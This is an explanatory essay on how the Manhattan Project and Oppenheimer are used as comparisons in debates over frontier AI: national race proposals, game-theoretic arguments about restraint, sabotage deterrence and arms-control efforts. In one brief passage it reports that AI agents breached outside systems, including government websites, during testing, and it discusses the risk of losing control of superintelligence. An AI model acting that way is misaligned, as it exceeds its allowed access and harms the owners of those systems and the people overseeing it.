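# The Manhattan Project and Oppenheimer comparison in arguments over frontier AI

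## The bomb project and how it became a comparison for AI

The Manhattan Project was the secret US-led programme, with British and Canadian participation, that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist, ran the laboratory that designed them. People who build, fund, govern and criticise artificial intelligence (AI) now often refer to this history. Analysts have likened AI to electricity, contact with extraterrestrials and some fifty other things, but Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, judged that the comparison with nuclear weapons had won out.

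The comparison usually concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Several companies doing that work say they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all of those tasks.

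### From fission to Hiroshima

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element little more than half as heavy, among the products. Their former colleague Lise Meitner, by then a refugee in Sweden, worked out with her nephew Otto Frisch that the uranium nucleus had split in two and released a great deal of energy. Frisch named the process fission, a word he borrowed from biology.

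Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany in 1933, was alarmed at once by the discovery of fission, because he had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions for years. If a neutron could split a nucleus and release more than one neutron, each of those could split another nucleus, and the reaction would multiply. Early in 1939, at Columbia University in New York, he and Walter Zinn confirmed that fission does release extra neutrons. Szilard asked physicists in America, Britain and France to keep such results out of the journals, where German scientists would read them. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined and published that spring, ending the attempt at voluntary secrecy after a few weeks.

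Szilard turned to governments instead. With help from his fellow Hungarians Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, he got Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt on 2 August 1939. In it, Einstein warned that extremely powerful bombs might be possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it now controlled. The letter reached Roosevelt in October, after war had broken out in Europe, and he set up a small Advisory Committee on Uranium. The committee's first grant was $6,000 for materials for the chain-reaction experiments of Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist at Columbia.

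The American effort moved slowly for the next two years, until British work sped it up. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms rather than tons of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions readily. In the summer of 1941 a British government committee concluded that such a bomb was feasible. Vannevar Bush, who ran Roosevelt's wartime research office, took the finding to the president that October. On 6 December, the day before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, Bush and his deputy told the leading scientists that the full effort would go ahead. The decision came three years after the discovery, and a working bomb took a little over three and a half years more. Anyone who calls for a Manhattan Project for AI has to say which of these two periods AI is in.

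The US Army took over construction in 1942 and in September gave command of the whole project to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Groves picked Oppenheimer to direct the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. It was an odd choice because Oppenheimer had never run anything large and his Communist friends and relatives worried army security. Most of the money went to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where huge plants separated uranium-235, and to Hanford, Washington, where reactors made plutonium, the other bomb material. The project cost about $2 billion, which Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* puts at some $30 billion in dollars of around 2019.

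Fear of a German bomb drove the project. Towards the end of 1944, Allied intelligence established that Germany was nowhere near having one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist on the British team, left Los Alamos that December because his reason for being there was gone. Almost everyone else stayed, and work did not slow when Germany surrendered in May 1945.

The scientists disagreed about whether to use the bomb. In June a group at the University of Chicago under James Franck, with Szilard among them, wrote what became known as the Franck Report. Martin and Halina recount that the group urged strongly against using the bomb militarily and foresaw an arms race, rising international tension and great difficulty in agreeing on control. Oppenheimer, whose name now stands for the troubled conscience of science, sat with Fermi and two others on the panel of scientists that advised the War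 Department. The panel replied that it saw no acceptable alternative to military use.

On 16 July 1945, the project tested a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert. The test, which Oppenheimer called Trinity, had the force of roughly 20,000 tons of TNT. Three years earlier, Teller had raised the possibility that such an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe's calculations had convinced his colleagues that it would not. American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August. Estimates of the dead by the end of that year range from about 110,000 to about 210,000, most of them civilians.

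### Oppenheimer after the war

Oppenheimer left Los Alamos that autumn and spent the next few years trying to bring the weapon under control, mostly from inside government. In 1946 he contributed many of the ideas behind an American plan for an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The Soviet Union rejected the version that the United States put to the United Nations, and tested its own bomb in August 1949. At the time, Oppenheimer chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb project. The committee recommended against a crash programme (a state effort that spends heavily to reach one technical goal in a few years) for the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, but President Harry Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

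The advice made Oppenheimer enemies, who used his old Communist associations against him. After a hearing in the spring of 1954, the Commission stripped him of his security clearance, which ended his influence on policy. In December 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, reversed the decision (Michigan Public, 2023).

Oppenheimer later worked to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but it is less clear that he regretted his part in making them. Popular accounts simplify this. When Christopher Nolan's film about him came out in 2023, Quartz wrote that he did both. He said in 1947 that physicists had "known sin", yet when reporters pressed him in Japan in 1960, he would not say that he regretted the bomb's technical success. A researcher who takes Oppenheimer as a model is taking someone who built the weapon, supported its use, and afterwards argued unsuccessfully for controls.

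### The comparison reaches AI

Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI predate both the film and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. By about 2019, Martin and Halina were describing them as "thick on the ground". Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had made one in the Washington newspaper *The Hill*. Ron Brachman, who had once directed research on cognitive systems at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told a DARPA conference that it would probably take a Manhattan Project to create a system with the competence of a three-year-old. At the same conference, DARPA announced $2 billion for AI over five years. People also described DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, as a Manhattan Project for AI, for which Martin and Halina cite a press report from January of that year.

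Most of these speakers wanted money and concentrated talent, and they paid little attention to the danger of the bomb. Martin and Halina argued against them in writing, saying that anyone who invokes such a famous project uses its authority and makes success seem guaranteed. They described five differences between the two cases and suggested the electrical grid as a better comparison.

Nolan's film shifted the emphasis to the danger. In the days before *Oppenheimer* opened on 21 July 2023, Nolan said that leading AI researchers "literally refer to this - right now - as their Oppenheimer moment". He said they were looking to history to ask what scientists owe the world when their inventions may have unintended consequences (Euronews, 2023). The phrase has since come to mean the point when the makers of a dangerous technology face what it may do, before it is settled how the technology will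 be used.

Nolan's own point was about accountability. Hollywood's writers were on strike, partly over AI, and he linked their dispute to the principle that innovators must answer for what they make. At a panel in New York that July, Quartz reported, he criticised innovators in Silicon Valley who did not want to take responsibility for what their algorithms do, and predicted that AI in defence systems would eventually be in charge of nuclear weapons. He repeated the remark about researchers in a radio interview the following month. It is weak evidence of what AI scientists think, because Nolan named nobody and was promoting a film. It also fits Oppenheimer himself rather loosely, since by the time of the Trinity test the scientists had almost no say in whether the bomb would be used.

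### Sam Altman's versions

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has used the comparison for more than a decade, though not always with the same meaning. His earliest recorded use is in an email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015, before OpenAI existed. *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, from the newsletter Internal Tech Emails, reproduces the email. Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he then ran, should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". He thought he could recruit many of the top fifty or so people, pay them on start-up terms and have a nonprofit hold the technology for the world.

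The reasoning is close to Szilard's in 1939, that the technology is coming and the right people should get there first. But Altman's rival was a company, his staff would have fitted in a lecture room, and he meant to give the result to the world, whereas Groves had kept his secret. Altman borrowed the bomb project's approach of gathering the best people around one goal.

In the summer of 2019, days after Microsoft agreed to put $1 billion into OpenAI, Altman likened the Manhattan Project to OpenAI in scale. Over dinner with Cade Metz, he called the wartime effort a "project on the scale of OpenAI — the level of ambition we aspire to." OpenAI had fewer than 100 employees at about that time. Altman also mentioned that he and Oppenheimer share a birthday, and paraphrased him: "Technology happens because it is possible." Metz described the dinner in a *New York Times* profile in spring 2023,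 which the NZ Herald reprinted.

Altman's paraphrase of Oppenheimer matters more than their shared birthday. In the closest sentence of his own, Oppenheimer said that the deep things in science are found because it was possible to find them. That is true enough of fission, which Hahn and Strassmann discovered while looking for something else. It is much less true of the bomb, which took a presidential decision and $2 billion. Metz understood Altman to be saying that AI will arrive one way or another, but the history of 1939 to 1941, when the science was public and very little was built, does not fit that view so neatly. At the same dinner, Altman said he worried that his company's work might do serious harm, or even destroy the world as people know it.

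Rather than treat the film as a warning, Altman posted on its opening weekend that he had hoped it would inspire a generation of children to become physicists and that it "really missed the mark on that", according to NDTV's *Open AI CEO Feels 'Oppenheimer' Failed To Inspire Children To Be Physicists*. Musk agreed. Singh (2023), in *Oppenheimer fails to impress ChatGPT maker Sam Altman and Twitter-owner Elon Musk*, reported that the film Altman found most inspiring was *Apollo 11*, about the first Moon landing. That autumn, without mentioning the bomb, Altman told *New York* magazine that he had much sympathy for the view that something like OpenAI "is supposed to be a government project", as quoted by Fortune (2023).

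Altman made the darkest version of the comparison in July 2025, on the comedian Theo Von's podcast. He said that at certain moments in the history of science, a group of scientists look at their creation and ask "What have we done?" Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman’s Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*, reports that his example was the scientists who watched the Trinity test. Windows Central took him to mean GPT-5, which OpenAI was about to release. Other outlets took him to mean AI in general, which fits his wording better.

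By 2026 other people were comparing Altman to Oppenheimer. Andrew Marantz, who investigated Altman for *The New Yorker* with Ronan Farrow, said on the magazine's radio programme that they make the comparison "because he compares himself to Oppenheimer", and does so constantly (WNYC Studios, *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*). Marantz heard in it a story of heroes and villains, with Google or China in place of the Nazis. "Constantly" may be accurate for the many conversations Marantz had, but in the statements collected here Altman mostly compares OpenAI's project to the Manhattan Project. He comes closest to comparing himself to Oppenheimer when he mentions their shared birthday and when he paraphrases him.

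In October 2026, a *Vanity Fair* interviewer told Altman that if this was the Manhattan Project, he was Oppenheimer. Altman replied that AI was the collective work of outstanding scientists and engineers, but said he did not want to be falsely modest. 凤凰网's *美媒批OpenAI首席执行官奥尔特曼* (2026), a Chinese digest of the American coverage, reports the exchange and Peggy Noonan's response in *The Wall Street Journal*. Noonan objected that Altman is a businessman, not a scientist, and that a government started and supervised the bomb project under the pressure of war, while private companies now race each other with too little public oversight. She thought Frankenstein was a better match, since he at least was not competing with another laboratory for the richest stock-market listing.

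### A model and a warning

People usually use the comparison in one of two ways. Some offer the bomb project as a model for a national AI programme. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued along these lines in 2024, and later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended such a programme. In February 2025, as Gibbons notes, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" while visiting Oak Ridge. Others, including Nolan and the Austrian hosts of a 2024 conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna, have used the project as a warning to those who build the technology.

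Advocates of an AI programme focus on 1939 to 1942, when a feared enemy seemed to be ahead and the US government was spending $6,000. People who use the comparison as a warning focus on 1945 to 1954, when the bomb existed and its makers found how little say they had over it.

The same person can give reasons both for racing to build a technology and for dreading it. *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity as ‘this weird emergent thing’* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Altman, in the podcast interview in which he recalled Trinity, also described a race among the AI companies and said that if OpenAI did not move quickly, someone else would. Szilard had also held both positions, but at different times. He pressed for the bomb in 1939 and in July 1945 petitioned against its use on Japan, after Germany's defeat had removed his reason for wanting it.

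## The argument for a national race

Szilard wanted an American bomb because he feared a German one. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a similar argument about superintelligence, with China as the rival, in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay he published online in June 2024. He now runs a hedge fund of the same name, so he has a financial stake in his predictions.

### Aschenbrenner's Project

Aschenbrenner argues for a government programme in a chapter called *IV. The Project*, starting with military power. He expects superintelligence to make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. An adversary might, for instance, have hacking abilities beyond any human's, or swarms of stealthy drones that could destroy a country's nuclear forces before that country could use them. A lead of a few months could then settle a war by giving one side a decisive military advantage, meaning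 that its rivals, even nuclear-armed ones, could no longer defend themselves or deter attack.

He also argues that a private start-up probably could not protect its models from an all-out effort by Chinese intelligence. The main secret is a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. In his view, researchers would need extreme vetting and constant monitoring, they would have to work in sealed government rooms with less freedom to leave, and the data centres would need protection against physical attack. The consultancy Gladstone AI spent a year studying the same problem. Its report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), concludes that Chinese agents have almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory, but it also warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

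Aschenbrenner also worries about who would command a superintelligence, because a chief executive with sole control of one might be able to overthrow the government. The US Army could do that already, he observes, but it is held back by centuries-old laws, courts and habits, such as generals' refusal to follow illegal orders. The special governance structures of AI companies, he says, collapsed the first time they were tested. He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days. He adds that rival companies may rush through the most dangerous stage of development, whereas a single project with a clear lead could use part of that lead to work on safety.

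Aschenbrenner concludes from this that the state will take charge. His model is the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Cloud companies, AI laboratories and the government would form a joint venture, which the laboratories would join more or less voluntarily. He thinks the state might nationalise the laboratories but would not have to. He concedes in a footnote that even a joint venture would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, since firms that make parts for American nuclear weapons may never possess a finished one. He would also drop some of the wartime secrecy, which kept the Manhattan Project from Congress and even the vice-president, and have the Senate confirm his Project's key officials.

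Leopold Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is a forecast. He thinks governments react late and then all at once, as the United States did over uranium between 1939 and 1941 and over Covid in March 2020. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, a government AI project, which he calls the Project, to be under way between late 2026 and 2028, and superintelligence to arrive by 2030. But he also calls the Project the only sane option and wants it to start early. That recommendation needs separate support, because a government could take over the laboratories as he predicts and make things worse.

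His concerns that the technology could be stolen, or commanded by people without legitimate authority, would be reasons to put it in public custody even if China did not exist. Of the reasons he gives, only the rivalry with China is a reason to hurry.

### The commission's recommendation

Five months after the essay, the USCC made the idea an official recommendation. The first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) calls for Congress to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under the proposal, Congress would give the executive branch authority to sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the funding for them. The defence secretary would give AI-related goods a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to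 fill those orders ahead of all others.

The commissioners named no sum and did not propose a way to control the result. They defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Most people in the field would call the second half of that definition superintelligence. Cleveland (2024) reported in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* that the commissioners had approved the annual report unanimously.

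Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who covers AI, objected the same day that the commission was calling for a militarised race with very little evidence in its report that the Chinese government was trying to build AGI. The commissioners defended the proposal mostly by pointing to the stakes. Jacob Helberg, a member who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that countries which are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Michael Kuiken, another member, told Axios (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that it was critical for the United States to get there first. He said that the programme would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. In those comments, neither man offered the evidence of a Chinese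 crash programme that Lovely had asked for.

The commission has not publicly repeated the recommendation in the same form. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) includes no AGI programme, although one item, on competition with China in advanced technology, is in a classified annex and its content is not public. The public recommendations include a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030 and rules that would let Chinese customers rent the most advanced chips through the cloud but not buy them.

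By 2026 the commission was paying more attention to how China uses AI across its economy. In March its research paper *Two Loops* (2026) warned that China could build an advantage on openly released models and data from its factories, even if American controls on chips for training succeeded. Kuiken, by then vice-chair, told Reuters in August that the commission's most important recommendation was a national data strategy, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026). The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) followed on 18 November, with one technology chapter on data and another on China's bid to control every layer of AI from chips to model weights. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) counted thirty recommendations and named AI, chips and data security as the main themes. This is a different contest from the one the commission described in 2024, because a country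 can lead in factory data while trailing in frontier models.

### The name in official use

The executive branch adopted the Manhattan Project name more readily than the plan for a national AI project. Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" at Oak Ridge in February 2025, and his department posted that May that AI was "the next Manhattan Project" and that the United States would win. On 24 November 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which he described as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He directed the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and the government's scientific data in one platform, train scientific models on it, and apply them to problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials.

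Like the bomb project, the Genesis Mission involves the national laboratories and a sense of urgency. But it aims to speed up science, not to build AGI, and the companies that build frontier models kept their models, staff and commercial plans. Its name is the only basis for counting it as the start of Aschenbrenner's Project.

Talk of public ownership grew in 2026, but for other reasons. In August the Congressional Research Service briefed Congress on whether the government might hold shares in AI companies, in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). The briefing is about investment and how society might distribute the wealth that AI creates. A government could own a tenth of an AI company for that purpose without guarding its model weights or directing its research.

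Aschenbrenner's forecast therefore has a mixed record so far. The mood changed roughly when he said it would. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies disclosed that month that AI agents had breached outside systems during testing, including government websites, and that a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic went viral. Aschenbrenner had expected autonomous hacking to be among the demonstrations that frightened officials. He had also expected the laboratories to go along with the government "voluntarily", and on 29 September their chiefs signed a safety accord with Trump, who had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" earlier that month.

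The measures Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to look very little like the Manhattan Project. Both companies pledged to slow down, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) found Congress and the president far from agreement about the government's role and proposed a commission to work it out. In early December 2026 the laboratories were still separate companies, and Congress had not appropriated trillions for a joint cluster. The forecast period has only just begun and runs to the end of 2028, so the forecast could still come true, but the government's position would have to change a great deal from what it was that autumn.

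### Whether there is a race

The Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent for racing, because its rival had decided against a full programme to build a bomb. Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at Cambridge, made this point in a 2022 essay, *Are you really in a race?* The German authorities made that decision in 1942, just as the American project was expanding, and kept only a modest research effort. Most of the scientists in America stayed on even after they learned that they had not been in a race. Belfield's second example was the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American analysts, including the young Daniel Ellsberg, believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. By the autumn of 1961 American intelligence could find only four Soviet ones. Belfield concluded that clever and well-meaning people can wrongly convince themselves that they are in a race, and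 so help to start one.

Defenders of the wartime decision can reasonably reply that nobody in America could have known in 1942 what Berlin had decided. The warning signs in Einstein's letter were real, and underestimating the German program might have lost the war. On this view, Szilard was right to press for the bomb on the evidence he had, and Belfield's history is an argument for good intelligence and a willingness to stop.

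Good intelligence about China's aims is hard to get. Kuiken led the commission's first delegation to China in seven years in July 2026, and complained afterwards that many of the meetings it had sought never took place. China plainly has capable AI developers, whereas Germany had no comparable bomb programme after 1942. It is less clear that Chinese developers are pursuing the same goal as American ones. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, constraints on the industry and Beijing's own priorities have pushed them to compete along other lines. In its 2025 quantum recommendation, the commission openly "presumes" that China is racing to build computers that can break codes and is probably hiding its best work. That presumption may be prudent, and even true, but a failure to find evidence for it could never correct it. Many of the Los Alamos scientists held a similar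 belief about Germany until late 1944.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argued that a race to build superintelligence would defeat its own purpose even if the race were real and the racers' premises were granted. Those premises are that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this, act rationally and care above all about their survival.

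If both hold, China has as much reason to fear an American project as the United States has to fear a Chinese one. A nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent might judge a limited attack on data centres or chip plants less dangerous than waiting. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to race without running that risk. China might not have grasped what superintelligence means, but then there is no race. The project might stay hidden, which they think unlikely at the necessary scale. Or China might believe that it could win, but that requires a race so close that the United States has no time to spare for safety. Espionage does not resolve the problem, because China keeps pace if it can steal the work and has more reason to attack if it cannot.

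The second danger is losing control of the system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that is in general, but they argue that gradual improvement would let other states keep up, so a decisive advantage implies a sudden jump, which leaves the least time to develop methods of control. The third danger is that whoever commands a system that can defeat every foreign army can also defeat domestic opponents, and a racing government would have built it quickly and in secret. On this last point, Aschenbrenner argues that elected governments have a better record with such power than chief executives do. This is a fair argument against having private companies build superintelligence, but Katzke and Futerman are comparing the national project with nobody building it.

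This problem arises only for people who accept the first premise. Someone who expects AI to strengthen countries gradually, as electricity did, can support keeping America ahead without expecting that to provoke a desperate attack, but they no longer have the main reason for a crash programme.

Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint but each will race if it expects the other to. The following example uses invented scores to rank the four outcomes for one state, with 4 the best.

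| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 4 | 1 |
| **State races** | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival races, holding back has an expected score of 4(1 − *p*) + 1*p*, or 4 − 3*p*, and racing has one of 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Racing has the higher expected score only when *p* is greater than one half. Both sides therefore hold back if each thinks the other probably will, and neither then has a reason to change course, but both race if each expects the other to race.

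The threshold depends on the scores. If holding back alone means subjugation and is scored −1 instead of 1, racing is the better choice once *p* passes one quarter, so a state that dreads losing will race on a fairly weak suspicion. Katzke and Futerman's own scores give a much higher threshold. Their printed table has an error, because on the usual reading, with the row player's score first, restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did. With the order reversed, the table gives the game they describe, with scores of 10, 2, 1 and 0, and a state should then race only if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is above eight in nine.

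Swapping the top two scores turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. If racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint 3, holding back has an expected score of 3 − 2*p* and racing 4 − 2*p*. Racing is better by one point at every value of *p*, so reassurance about the rival's intentions makes no difference. Both states race and get 2 each, when mutual restraint would have given them 3.

Several advocates of racing think this ranking is closer to the truth. Elsewhere in his essay Aschenbrenner dismisses arms control in the early period of superintelligence as unstable, because a state that broke out of an agreement could quickly gain a large advantage. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 of a coalition of democracies using AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and hoped for an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A government that shared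 that hope would rank winning above a draw. Katzke and Futerman reply that such a ranking leaves out war, loss of control and the end of democracy at home, any of which could turn the victory into a disaster. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise hold that self-interest alone could lead states to a moratorium. The underlying disagreement is over how likely a winner is to survive winning, and nobody has a good estimate of that. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 Amodei himself called on the industry to slow down.

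Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which racing remains rational. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10 per cent. It believes that if it abstains, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it regards as equally as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about its survival would go ahead. It would stop if an agreement brought the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 per cent, so the case for racing depends on whether such an agreement is possible.

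### Sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They argued that a Manhattan Project for AI assumes rivals will do nothing while they lose everything. They thought rivals would start with spying, go on to covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and if necessary bomb the data centres, which are too large and use too much power to hide. They built a doctrine around the resulting standoff, which they named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They were not against competing with China, and wanted more chip-making in America and tighter control of where chips go, but they opposed an open bid for dominance.

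Their argument requires fewer assumptions than Katzke and Futerman's. It holds if a rival believes that the project might succeed, even if superintelligence would confer no such advantage. In a war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, states that were falling behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. This gives the argument some support, although players in a game risk nothing by attacking. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war.

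It is less certain that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace. Deterrence works when each side knows which acts will bring retaliation, and no one has said which training run would provoke sabotage. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2025 that the scheme would need changes to meet the conditions for deterrence. A rival would also have to consider how the United States might respond to an attack on its territory. Aschenbrenner expects sabotage and even outright attack, and cites both as reasons for a government project, since companies cannot defend data centres against a foreign military.

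The history of the bomb project includes one precedent for sabotage, carried out by the Allies. In February 1943, British-trained Norwegian commandos blew up the heavy water equipment at Vemork in Norway to keep heavy water from the German nuclear programme. The raid succeeded, and it did not start a war because the two sides were already at war. Germany had given up on a full bomb programme in 1942.

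## The argument for restraint

People who argue for restraint want the builders of a dangerous technology, and the governments behind them, to limit their own work, whereas the commandos at Vemork set out to stop another country's bomb. They cite as precedents the scientists who objected to the bomb while their own project was building it, and the American offer of international control in 1946. Their opponents can cite the same events, because the arms race went ahead anyway.

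### The Vienna conference

Diplomats took up the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" at a conference on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little human oversight, rather than on frontier AI. Austria hosted the conference in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024, and more than 1,000 people attended, including officials from 144 countries. In *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation*, Klare (2024) quoted Alexander Schallenberg, the Austrian foreign minister: "This is the Oppenheimer moment of our generation." Schallenberg added that the window for prevention was closing. The hosts used the phrase again in their closing summary, which Dawn quoted, and warned that geopolitical tensions could lead "a major scientific breakthrough down a very dangerous path".

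Austria wanted a binding treaty that would ban weapons that could not be used lawfully or were ethically unacceptable, and regulate all others. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), which took part, nearly every speaker called for urgent action, but they disagreed about what kind and where to negotiate it. Most of the governments present, including Brazil, Mexico and South Africa, favoured a treaty through the UN General Assembly. The United States, Britain, Japan and several others preferred to keep the subject within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions require consensus and any member can block a text. The United States and Britain also favoured voluntary limits. The conference did not resolve these disagreements, and the summary that Austria sent to the UN Secretary-General was not binding.

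Some participants in the Vienna conference also worry about frontier AI. One is Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, whose keynote speech appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. But a treaty of the kind Austria wanted would limit what an army may use in battle, without stopping a company from training a more capable general-purpose model.

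The UN talks have moved slowly in the two and a half years since Schallenberg's warning. Secretary-General António Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations. By August, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that said they were ready to negotiate from a text drafted by a UN expert group. Seven countries, including Austria, proposed doing so at a conference in Geneva in November. The delegates instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, the Associated Press reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, attributed the outcome to Russia, which blocked formal negotiations, and activists also blamed the United States.

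### Why the builders carried on

The Manhattan Project scientists knew what they were making. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) searched Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* for their reasons, to understand why people at AI companies keep building something they think might destroy civilisation.

Fear of the enemy is the most familiar reason for building a dangerous weapon. In 1940, Frisch and Peierls told the British government that an atomic bomb was possible. They warned that it would probably kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it, but they recommended having one anyway because Germany might be building its own. They argued that no shelter would withstand such a bomb, so the best defence would be a threat to retaliate in kind.

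Others thought the bomb was coming whatever they did. James Chadwick, the British physicist who discovered the neutron, decided in the spring of 1941 that some country would build it sooner or later. He began taking sleeping pills, and told an interviewer in 1969 that he had not missed a night in 28 years. By 1943 he was leading the British mission to the Manhattan Project.

Tallarita also found people who understood the danger in theory but could not quite believe in it. The chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience in 1904 that whoever released the energy in heavy atoms could destroy the earth, but he thought this unlikely. Tallarita admits that he has reacted similarly to AI. He read Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence in 2015 and has pestered friends about the danger ever since, but he hasn't changed how he lives.

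Tallarita concludes from these parallels that people will very probably build superintelligence if it is feasible. He puts too much trust in Chadwick's sense that the bomb was inevitable. Chadwick was right that other countries would get the bomb, but the Allied effort hastened the outcome that its members thought inevitable. Germany did not get the bomb during the war, and the Soviet Union had it by 1949 with the help of spies inside the Manhattan Project.

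Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gives two of the same reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls a pause infeasible and writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Nobody at Los Alamos could have given his other reasons. He went into AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up the search for treatments for major diseases. Los Alamos also had no competitors to influence, whereas Amodei thinks a careful AI company can make its competitors more careful. He expects this "Race to the Top" because competitors copy the company's published safety methods and do not want to lose recruits to it.

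The claim that Anthropic lowers the overall risk is hard to check, since nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic. Amodei concedes that a leading company also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, more than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Dan Hendrycks (2026) suspects some AI developers of a motive that has no wartime parallel. In *Suicidal Compassion*, he writes that utilitarians at the companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. This is a critic's account of other people's motives, and it differs greatly from the reasons Amodei gives in public. If many developers have this motive, though, removing the foreign rival would not make them stop.

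### What the dissenters achieved

Szilard's attempt to keep fission research out of the journals collapsed in 1939 but partly succeeded in 1940, when he persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. Walther Bothe in Heidelberg tested less pure graphite and got a discouraging result, and the German programme relied on heavy water from Norway. Historians disagree about how much difference this made. But in 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

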